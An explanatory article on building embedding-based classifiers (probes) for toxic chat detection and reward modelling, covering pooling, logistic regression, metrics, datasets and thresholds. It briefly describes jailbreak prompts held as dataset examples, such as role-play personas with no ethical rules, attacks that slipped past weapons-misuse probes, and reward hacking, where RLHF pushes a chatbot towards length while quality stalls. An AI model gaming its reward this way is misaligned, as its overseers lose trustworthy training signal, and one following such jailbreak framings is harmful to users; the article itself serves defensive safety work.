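# Toxic chat detection and reward modelling with classifiers built on language model embeddings

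## The two tasks and the classifiers used for them

An embedding classifier, also called a probe, is a small statistical model that turns the internal numbers a language model computes for a text into a label or a score. Training changes only this small model, not the language model, which may have billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). Companies and researchers who work on chatbots use embedding classifiers for toxic chat detection and reward modelling, among other tasks. In toxic chat detection, the classifier labels whether a user's message is toxic or seeks harmful output. In reward modelling, it learns to give higher scores to the chatbot responses people prefer.

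For both tasks, the usual alternative to a probe is a second, whole language model, which developers call a guard model when it detects toxicity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost. A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers the chatbot has already computed, and Google DeepMind now runs such probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. But a probe needs access to the chatbot's internals. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) points out that guard models need only the text, so they work with any chatbot, including one that a developer can reach only over the internet.

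### From a text to one vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each vector is a list of numbers of fixed length, 2,048 in Google's small model Gemma-2B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Khatri describes the result, which researchers call the residual stream, as a running sum. After a few layers, the vector at "shot" depends on whether "tequila" or "gun" came before it.

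Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, describe the vectors a model computes for a message as a three-dimensional table of layers, tokens and vector coordinates. A 50-token message in a model with 32 layers produces 1,650 vectors, counting the initial lookup as a layer. A simple classifier needs a single vector, so the developer has to choose a layer and then reduce its token vectors to one, a step known as pooling.

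Classifiers often use embeddings from a model's middle layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, tried layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 of the 32-layer model Mistral-7B-Instruct and got the best results from layer 16. They kept only the last token's vector. Each position in a chatbot model draws only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last position can reflect the whole message.

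The other standard method is averaging, which sets each coordinate of the pooled vector to the mean of that coordinate over all tokens. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies it to the chatbot's reply instead of the user's message, averaging over up to 64 generated tokens to get one vector for each of the model's 34 layers. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens.

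The choice between averaging token scores and taking their maximum matters most for long texts. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a 20-token message the average is 2, which counts as toxic. In a 1,000-token message with the same ten harmful tokens, the average is −0.94, so the classifier misses the harmful passage. Taking the maximum would catch it, but a single odd token could then cause a false alarm.

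### Logistic regression

The classifier that recurs most often is logistic regression. Write x for the pooled vector, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant. The classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x means: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the products. The outer function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88 and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. In toxic chat detection p serves as the estimated probability that the message is toxic, and the classifier flags the message if p reaches a threshold.

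Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p if the message is toxic and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. This loss penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. The classifier has very few weights. Meyoyan and Del Corro count about 3,000 trained parameters for a pooled linear classifier on a Llama model, compared with 7 billion for the guard model Llama Guard. Small neural networks can replace logistic regression. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) build such reward models with under 600,000 parameters and train them in seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

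Logistic regression is linear, so scoring the average of the token vectors gives the same result as averaging the tokens' individual scores. Its weights define one direction in embedding space, and a text's score depends only on how far its average vector lies along that direction.

### One message, or two responses

A toxicity classifier labels a single message as toxic or not. Most of this work uses the ToxicChat benchmark, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled from real messages to the open chatbot Vicuna. They kept only the first message of each conversation and labelled it 1 (toxic) or 0. Jailbreaks, which are messages that try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, count as toxic even when their wording looks harmless.

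Reward modelling starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or an automatic check has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model scores each response separately, and its prediction is right if the chosen response scores higher. The usual training formula, due to Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every reward changes no comparison, whereas adding 5 to every toxicity sum would flag nearly everything. A reward model used for ranking therefore doesn't need the threshold that a toxicity classifier does.

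### What happens to the score

Toxicity scores are used to decide how to handle messages in live traffic. In the simplest arrangement, described by Meyoyan and Del Corro, the probe runs while the chatbot processes the message, and a flag stops the reply before the user sees any of it. A flag can also send the message to another model. For example, when a safety classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has a less capable model answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can turn off this rerouting in the settings, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

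In toxic chat detection, an error affects one person at a time. A false alarm frustrates a legitimate user, and a miss lets a harmful request through. The weight given to each depends on the harm involved. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months later to reduce false alarms.

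False alarms also do less harm if a flag leads only to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more computation. The probe can raise many false alarms, since most of them only add some computation and never reach the user. The complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

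*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more probable. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the top score. Developers also use the scores to filter training data.

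In RLHF, an error in the reward model can affect many of the chatbot's responses. If the reward model gives long answers high scores whatever they contain, training pushes the chatbot towards length at every step, and the reward rises while the answers get no better or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified training process with one prompt, some errors are harmless and others help. A wrong score for a response that the chatbot almost never writes has next to no effect. An error can help when the chatbot often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes an excellent one. A correct middling score can then draw the chatbot towards the mediocre response and stall progress for a long time, whereas a wrongly low score steers it away.

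### Measuring the errors

Take 1,000 invented messages, of which 70 are toxic, about the proportion in ToxicChat. A classifier flags 100 of them.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic: 50/100, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags: 50/70, or 71%.
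- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 59%. It stays low if either of the two is low.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags: 50/930, or 5.4%.
- Accuracy is the share of all messages that it gets right: 930/1,000, or 93%.

A classifier that flagged nothing would also reach 93% accuracy. For this reason, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI in online posts, avoids accuracy. Only 14.6% of its posts are toxic, so it relies mainly on F1 for the toxic class and on a measure of agreement with human labels. Precision and recall can also differ widely. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues measured 90.9% precision and 2.7% recall for Perspective API, a widely used moderation service. A text classifier they trained on ToxiGen, an older toxicity dataset, had 20.4% precision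 and 61.3% recall.

F1 can also mislead, because a classifier can score higher on it while wrongly flagging many more harmless messages. In results from Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B scored 87.9% accuracy and an F1 of 29.0 when simply asked whether each message was toxic, while logistic regression on its embeddings scored 66.2% accuracy and an F1 of 40.8. Wu and colleagues state that 7.33% of their 2,853 test messages were toxic, but the logistic regression scores are arithmetically possible only if at least 11.7% were. The 7.33% probably describes the whole of ToxicChat, and the test messages are probably the hand-labelled ones, which exclude those that an automatic filter had passed as harmless. Counts from Lin and colleagues put the toxic share of the hand-labelled messages near 13%. At that share, the prompted model caught about one toxic message in five, while the embedding classifier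 caught about nine in ten but also flagged more than a third of the harmless messages, which is too many for most chatbot operators to let it block messages unaided.

All of these figures depend on the threshold the developer sets, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the chance that a random toxic message scores above a random harmless one. The table's messages form 70 × 930 = 65,100 such pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the toxic message scores higher. Random guessing would give 0.5. When toxic messages are rare, many of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its AUROC is good. In the table, half the flags are wrong with a false-positive rate of only 5.4%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless messages, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 93%.

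The area under the precision-recall curve is more sensitive to this. It summarises precision at every level of recall as the threshold changes, and random guessing scores only the share of messages that are toxic, which is 0.07 in the example. Meyoyan and Del Corro report an area of 0.81 and an F1 of 73.5% on ToxicChat for their simplest pooled classifier.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages are toxic, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are toxic. A classifier can rank every toxic message above every non-toxic one and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if all its scores lie between 0.90 and 0.99.

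The standard measure for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the highest score. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where each comparison has one good response and three bad ones. Ranking accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues found that variants which weight mistakes by their harm to training usually predicted the trained chatbot's quality better, though sometimes still weakly. Calibration can also be measured for reward models, once their scores are converted into probabilities that each response is the best. On RewardBench 2, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect.

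### What developers gave up

Older text classifiers used hand-designed features. A typical example is TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each vocabulary word appears in it, giving less weight to words that are common across all texts. Such features capture context-dependent meaning poorly. "How do I kill a frozen process?" is harmless despite the word "kill", and a dangerous request can be made entirely in polite, ordinary words. The problem is acute in chat. Lin and colleagues observe that chat users mostly ask questions or give instructions, and that the toxicity is less explicit than on social media. Embeddings also reflect the surrounding words, and classifiers built on them often perform much better.

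The old columns had names, however, so a developer could delete one. If a disease classifier had learned to rely on the hospital's name, deleting that column ended the name's direct influence. Deletion was never a complete fix, because other columns could carry the same information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a job recommender without a gender column, which can still infer gender from a first name such as Alice. Even then, the developer could measure how much the predictions varied with gender and penalise the classifier for it.

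A language model represents far more concepts than its embeddings have coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several concepts and each concept spreads over many coordinates. Deleting one coordinate to remove an unwanted property, such as a hospital's name, would leave most of that property in place and slightly damage other concepts. A developer could train a separate probe to find each unwanted property, but that requires a labelled dataset for every property, including those nobody has thought of yet. Wu and colleagues instead split the embedding into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

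## Choosing training and test data for toxic chat detection

Training an embedding classifier requires messages labelled as toxic or harmless. Before 2023, most such data came from social media, which is a poor match for chatbots because toxic requests to a chatbot are often polite. In one ToxicChat message, a user asks for an IQ ranking of human races and ends with "Thanks!". In another, a user tells the chatbot to play DUDE, an AI that can do anything. Neither message contains the kind of words that mark a tweet as abusive.

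When Lin and colleagues ran several existing tools on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic, which is slightly worse than flagging messages at random.

### Building ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues randomly sampled messages that people sent to Vicuna's public demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They removed messages of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English messages, and masked personal details. The final dataset has 10,166 opening messages, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

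Those shares come from an unusual group of users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studies a larger collection, partly from the same demo, and describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models and tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. ToxicChat contains only opening messages, so 7% is probably more than a customer-service chatbot would see.

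Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves, because the messages might still have contained private information. They took their definition of toxicity from earlier research on offensive social media posts. On a shared trial of 720 messages, they agreed 96.11% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because only 7.22% of the trial messages were toxic, and two people who each flagged that share at random would agree on 86.6% of messages. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If 96.11% is the average over pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.71. After the trial, two annotators labelled each message and the group discussed every conflict. GPT-4 then rechecked the non-toxic labels.

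To reduce manual labelling, Lin and colleagues used Perspective API, which gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They automatically labelled messages that scored under about 0.037 as non-toxic, a threshold far below the 0.7 above which Perspective's website recommended flagging texts. In the first batch of 7,599 messages, 4,668 scored below the threshold. People labelled the other 2,931, plus a second batch of 2,756. Lin and colleagues report that the released data contains 5,634 hand-labelled messages after some removals.

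The evidence that this was safe comes from the trial, where the filter missed one of the 48 toxic messages, or 2%. With so few toxic messages, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%. If the second batch was as toxic as the trial, a 2% miss rate would leave about 11 toxic messages among the 4,668, and an 11% miss rate would leave about 65. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 720 messages.

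Even 65 missed messages would be only 1.4% of those the filter passed, but most would be polite requests for something harmful, because Perspective tends to give low scores to texts without rude words. A classifier trained on them would learn to treat such requests as harmless. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, so researchers can rerun the filter only until then.

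Later studies usually test only on hand-labelled messages. In the current version, 12.7% of these are toxic or jailbreaks, according to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). Lin and colleagues also say they scored only the hand-labelled part. But HateBERT's precision and recall are arithmetically possible only if at most about 8% of the test messages were toxic, so the 2023 scores probably include messages that the filter labelled. Those scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

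### The 2023 transfer experiment

To find out whether older data could replace real chat messages, Lin and colleagues trained roberta-base, a small text encoder, separately on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on ToxicChat's training half. They tested every version on ToxicChat's other half and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Kind of text | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
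|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | Tweets | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | Statements generated by GPT-3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentences from web pages | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | Conversations with three older chatbots | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | Mixed | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | Messages to Vicuna | 72.1 | 83.5 |

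ConvAbuse, the only older set made of conversations with chatbots, did best among the six, though its F1 varied a lot between runs. Combining all six did worse than using either of the best two alone.

Jailbreak recall, the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags, needs to be reported separately because it doesn't always rise with F1. The classifier trained on the combined set had the third-best F1 of the older options but flagged only 5% of jailbreaks. The one trained on ToxiGen had a low F1 but flagged 80%. The test half contains only about 90 jailbreaks, so each one changes recall by about a percentage point.

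Training on ToxicChat beats training on ConvAbuse by 20 points partly because the test data also comes from ToxicChat. The training and test halves were collected in the same two weeks and labelled by the same four annotators, so they share a standard for what counts as toxic. Users also copy jailbreak templates from one another, so the training half may contain near-copies of test messages.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reply helps detection, since a refusal might indicate that a request is toxic. Training on the reply alone lowered F1 to 63.3 and jailbreak recall to 54.4%. Training on the message and reply together gave an F1 of 72.6 and a jailbreak recall of 82.8%, both within run-to-run variation of the results from the message alone. This evidence, from one chatbot and one encoder, suggests that developers can block messages before the chatbot answers with little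 loss in detection performance.

### Newer datasets and their definitions of harm

ToxicChat has only about 720 toxic messages, doesn't record the type of harm, and has a licence that forbids commercial use. Several newer datasets are larger or more detailed. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, most of which GPT-4 generated. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset from Nvidia that companies can use commercially.

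Three more datasets appeared in 2026. ExpGuardMix, from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers finance, medicine and law. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged nine existing datasets into GuardZoo and relabelled everything under one scheme. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel difficult WildGuardMix prompts to make a small dataset called AIMS.

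| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Labels | Who assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 messages | Users of one chatbot | Toxic or not, jailbreak or not | Four researchers and Perspective |
| WildGuardMix | About 92,000 items | Mostly GPT-4; about 2% of training items from real users | Harmful request, refusal, harmful response | Mostly GPT-4 for training, people for testing |
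| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 items | Prompts written to test chatbots, and jailbreaks found online | Safe, "Needs Caution" or a type of harm | Twelve annotators; three language models for responses |
| ExpGuardMix | 58,928 items | GPT-4o for the three fields, older datasets for the rest | Harmless or one of 13 types of harm | Three language models; experts for testing |
| GuardZoo | 32,460 items | Nine datasets, including the first three here | Safe or any of 15 types of harm | Three language models where they agreed, otherwise people |
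| AIMS | 1,275 prompts | Difficult WildGuardMix prompts | Harmful or not, plus the user's aim in a sentence | People |

The definitions conflict most over jailbreaks. ToxicChat labels every jailbreak toxic, even one that asks Vicuna to play "Peebo", a chatbot with no ethical rules, and requests nothing harmful yet. WildGuardMix has more than 15,000 prompts that use jailbreak tactics for a harmless purpose, and labels them harmless. A classifier that has learned WildGuardMix's rule perfectly will therefore get some ToxicChat prompts wrong.

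Datasets also differ in whether they judge the message or the whole exchange. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits ToxicChat under a policy that looks at the chatbot's response, which reverses many labels. If the chatbot refused a jailbreak, or if the reply is missing from the data, the exchange counts as safe because nothing harmful happened. By contrast, Aegis 2.0's annotators labelled whole conversations, and Ghosh and colleagues then gave each prompt its conversation's label, arguing that a prompt which draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe. But they took the answers from Mistral-7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests, so an innocent question with a bad answer may carry an unsafe label.

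Some messages can't be clearly labelled safe or unsafe under any rule. Aegis annotators could mark these "Needs Caution", and a developer can later count them as either. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe in their experiments, noting that a gaming chatbot can tolerate dark humour that a business product can't. Other messages require specialist knowledge to label. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading someone.

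Annotators disagree fairly often even with written guidelines. Three people labelled each prompt in WildGuardMix's test set, and their kappa was 0.55. This is lower than I would first expect from my estimate for ToxicChat, but about half of the test prompts are harmful and many are disguised requests, which are harder to judge.

 Aegis annotators agreed about 74% of the time, without a correction for chance.

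People agree with language models' labels less often on hard cases than on average. When Rao and colleagues audited 500 of GPT-4's labels, people agreed with 92% of the labels on prompts. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel prompts that a classifier had scored between 0.35 and 0.65, and the new labels matched the original ones only 72% of the time. Most of the conflicts involved disguised requests. The human annotators also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.55, so not every mismatch is GPT-4's mistake.

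### How well the newer datasets transfer

The 2023 transfer scores are now history. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, repeated the comparison with a guard model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on one dataset at a time and measured F1 on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
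|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Training on the dataset that matches the test set still gives the best score in every comparison. On ToxicChat, training on outside data now lowers the score by 13 to 14 points, compared with 20 points for the best older dataset in 2023. Better training data may not explain all of this improvement, because the guard model is far larger than roberta-base.

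Conflicting definitions could explain some of the remaining gap. GuardZoo can be used to check this because all its items follow one definition. Mo and colleagues trained guard models on seven of its sources and held out ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation dataset for testing. F1 fell from about 90 on the seven training sources to between 37 and 66 on the two held-out ones.

Part of that fall occurs because unsafe items were rarer in the held-back data, which lowers F1 even if the classifier is just as good. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 60% of the familiar test items were unsafe, compared with at most 24% of the held-back ones. For Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, this difference alone would produce a fall of roughly the observed size. It can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught over 90% of the unsafe items from familiar sources and at most about 35%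 of the others. Unfamiliar text can therefore make a classifier much worse even when the definition stays the same, though how much worse depends on the model.

A small amount of real chat data in the training set can substantially improve toxic chat detection. Rao and colleagues included 1,888 real user messages among WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items. When they left these out, F1 on ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5, while F1 on the WildGuardMix test set barely changed. A developer who tested only on WildGuardMix would have missed the benefit of the real messages.

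### A procedure for choosing data

1. Write the definition first. Settle the cases on which existing datasets conflict, such as jailbreaks with a harmless purpose, swearing, and requests too vague to judge. Then have two people relabel a few hundred messages from each candidate dataset under the new definition, and drop or relabel the kinds of message that conflict with it.

2. Build the training set around real messages to the chatbot in question, if its users have agreed to this. For research, ToxicChat is a reasonable substitute. Add examples from Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix for harms that are rare in real traffic, after checking the licence. If a filter reduces the labelling work, have people label a random sample of what it passes as harmless. If 300 such messages contain nothing toxic, the toxic share among them is probably below 1%.

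3. Draw the test set at random from later traffic and have people label all of it. Remove near-copies of training messages. A thousand messages may be too few: with 70 toxic ones among them, a measured recall of 71% has a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 81%.

4. Keep one outside dataset for a final check and make no decisions with it. Ferrao and colleagues used ToxicChat's training half to choose between versions of their models, so their scores on its test half say less about how those models would handle a wholly new source.

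5. Collect a separate harmless set to measure the false-positive rate. It should contain several thousand ordinary messages, because a rate of 1% produces only three false alarms in 300 messages but about 30 in 3,000. The messages that Perspective passed for ToxicChat are a poor choice, since they are the easiest ones and may include some toxic messages. Add a group of harmless messages that resemble toxic ones, such as a question about how to "fire away" in a debate. WildGuardMix has about 6,000 direct prompts that look harmful or touch on sensitive topics but are safe. Report this group's false-positive rate separately, because such messages are much rarer in ordinary traffic.

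## Training a toxicity classifier and setting its threshold

After collecting labelled messages, a developer chooses a layer and a pooling method, trains a classifier on the pooled vectors, and sets the score above which it flags a message. Most of the detailed evidence on these choices comes from AI companies that use probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. The conversations they monitor can be far longer than the opening messages in ToxicChat, so some of their findings matter less for ordinary toxic chat.

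### Choosing a layer

A middle layer is a reasonable default. Layer 16 of 32 worked best for Wu and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues also read a middle layer for the Gemini probes. But the best layer can depend on the classifier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of classifier on the inputs to blocks 23, 26 and 30 of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They chose block 26 for three kinds and block 30 for the other three. Comparing a few layers on held-out messages takes little compute, because the language model computes them all in one pass.

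A classifier can also use every layer at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the concatenated vectors from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the all-layer probe, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

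A probe that reads all layers adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, against about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. Overfitting is a bigger concern, because that probe would have about 188,000 weights and the training half of ToxicChat has only about 360 toxic messages. A single layer is therefore the safer starting point.

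### Choosing a pooling method

Kramár and colleagues measured how often averaging over all tokens hides a short harmful passage in a long text. They trained probes on short prompts only, then tested them on cyberattack requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code. They also tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
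|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens that the classifier has learned to treat as important. This did not solve the problem by itself, since hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few harmful ones. Taking the average over a short window that slides along the text, and keeping the highest result, did help.

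For example, suppose a text has ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 5, and all its other tokens score −1. With plain averaging, a ten-token window over the harmful passage scores 5. A single odd token that scores 5 would raise its window only to −0.4, which is below a threshold of 0. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token, so the same odd token would raise it from −1 to 2. That may be why it flagged so many harmless prompts.

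An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much.

The last token's vector has a different weakness because it shifts as texts get longer. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a method that compares a prompt's last-token vectors with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. On Aegis 2.0, AUROC averaged 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554, which is close to guessing, for prompts of more than 1,000. Using longer examples for longer prompts raised the long-prompt average to 0.722. Reading a vector at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828. The method involves no training, but a trained classifier could well have the same problem if all its training messages are short.

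A developer can also make the last token's vector more informative by adding a question after the message, such as "Does this message ask for dangerous biological information?", and reading the vector at the end of the question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends this method when the extra computation is available, because the classifier then needs less training data and generalises well.

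The choice between a plain average and a window matters much less for messages as short as most of ToxicChat's. A plain average is fine to start with, and a window is worth adding once users begin pasting in documents.

### Scoring a reply as the chatbot writes it

Some probes score the conversation after every token so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. Training them is difficult because each label usually covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would train the probe to score that paragraph at 0.5.

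Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to fix this. They replaced each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens, written z̄, and they weighted each token's loss by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where τ is a constant that they set to 1 and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a smoothed score of 3 then gets about 400 times the weight of a token at −3. In a harmful exchange, the opening paragraph hardly counts, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, an isolated high score gets nearly all the weight, and training pushes it down. Either change alone let fewer attacks through than ordinary training, and the two together worked best.

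Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model split each conversation into passages and label each passage separately. They measured the results with a partial AUROC, which counts only false-positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that guessing scores 0.5. In one matched comparison, passage labels raised this figure from 0.64 to 0.90 for finding harmful requests within a conversation. One label per conversation worked slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. The labels should therefore cover the unit that the developer plans to act on, so a classifier that blocks whole messages can use message labels like ToxicChat's.

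### Logistic regression or a larger classifier

In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the linear probe with plain averaging had an overall weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for their chosen probe, which combines a small neural network with windowed attention. But the two probes differ in pooling as well as size, and the biggest improvements were on long attacks and jailbreaks. On short attacks, the gap was only five percentage points.

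The Beam probe has about 350,000 parameters and is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a running summary of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues compared it with a small neural network that scores each token separately. The recurrent probe was better at locating harmful passages in long conversations, with a partial AUROC of 0.884 against 0.835. The two were about equally good on single requests from CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta (0.867 and 0.866), and after training on 10,000 labelled passages, roughly the number of messages in ToxicChat. A memory of the conversation therefore seems to add very little for single messages and a dataset of that size.

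None of this compares logistic regression with a small network on toxic chat. Logistic regression is still the natural first choice because it is quick to train and easy to inspect. With the penalty described below, it also has a single best solution, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This usually cut the test error by about 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point, while switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design cut it by 3.9 points.

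### Class weights and regularisation

When only 7.1% of training messages are toxic, the harmless ones dominate the loss. A common remedy is to weight the classes so that each contributes half the total. Each toxic message then counts about 13 times as much as a harmless one.

If the classifier is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities, weighting toxic messages 13 times as heavily adds log 13, or about 2.6, to every message's sum w·x + b. A message with a 7.1% chance of being toxic then scores 0.5, but the ranking of messages stays the same. A developer who sets the threshold separately gains nothing from this shift, and has to subtract the 2.6 from the sum before using the scores as probabilities. Real classifiers are not perfectly flexible, so the weighting can change the ranking a little, and it is worth testing the classifier both with and without it.

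Some evidence suggests that discarding harmless messages to balance the classes can make a classifier worse. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. When they had only a few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers.

Regularisation keeps the weights small, usually by adding λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression on embeddings often needs it because, with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred toxic messages, some direction may separate the training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, doubling all the weights would then always reduce the loss, so training would push the scores ever closer to 0 and 1, even for new messages that the classifier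 gets wrong.

The usual procedure is to rescale the coordinates to a similar spread, try several values of λ, each ten times the last, and keep the one that does best on validation messages. The right strength depends on the amount of data. Alfano and colleagues had over a million labelled passages, used a mild form of this penalty, and trained for four passes through the data. Kramár and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through theirs and saw little or no overfitting.

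### Setting the threshold

Suppose a classifier catches 70% of toxic chats and flags 1% of harmless ones. How useful its flags are depends on how common toxic chats are. Here is what happens with 10,000 chats:

| | 7.1% toxic, as in ToxicChat | 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 710 | 10 |
| Hits | 497 | 7 |
| False alarms | 93 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 7% |

The classifier and the threshold are the same in both columns. To regain 84% precision at the lower rate of toxic chats while still catching seven of them, the classifier could flag only about one harmless chat in 7,600, a false-positive rate of 0.013%. Even measuring a rate that low is hard, because a developer would need about 76,000 harmless chats to see ten false alarms.

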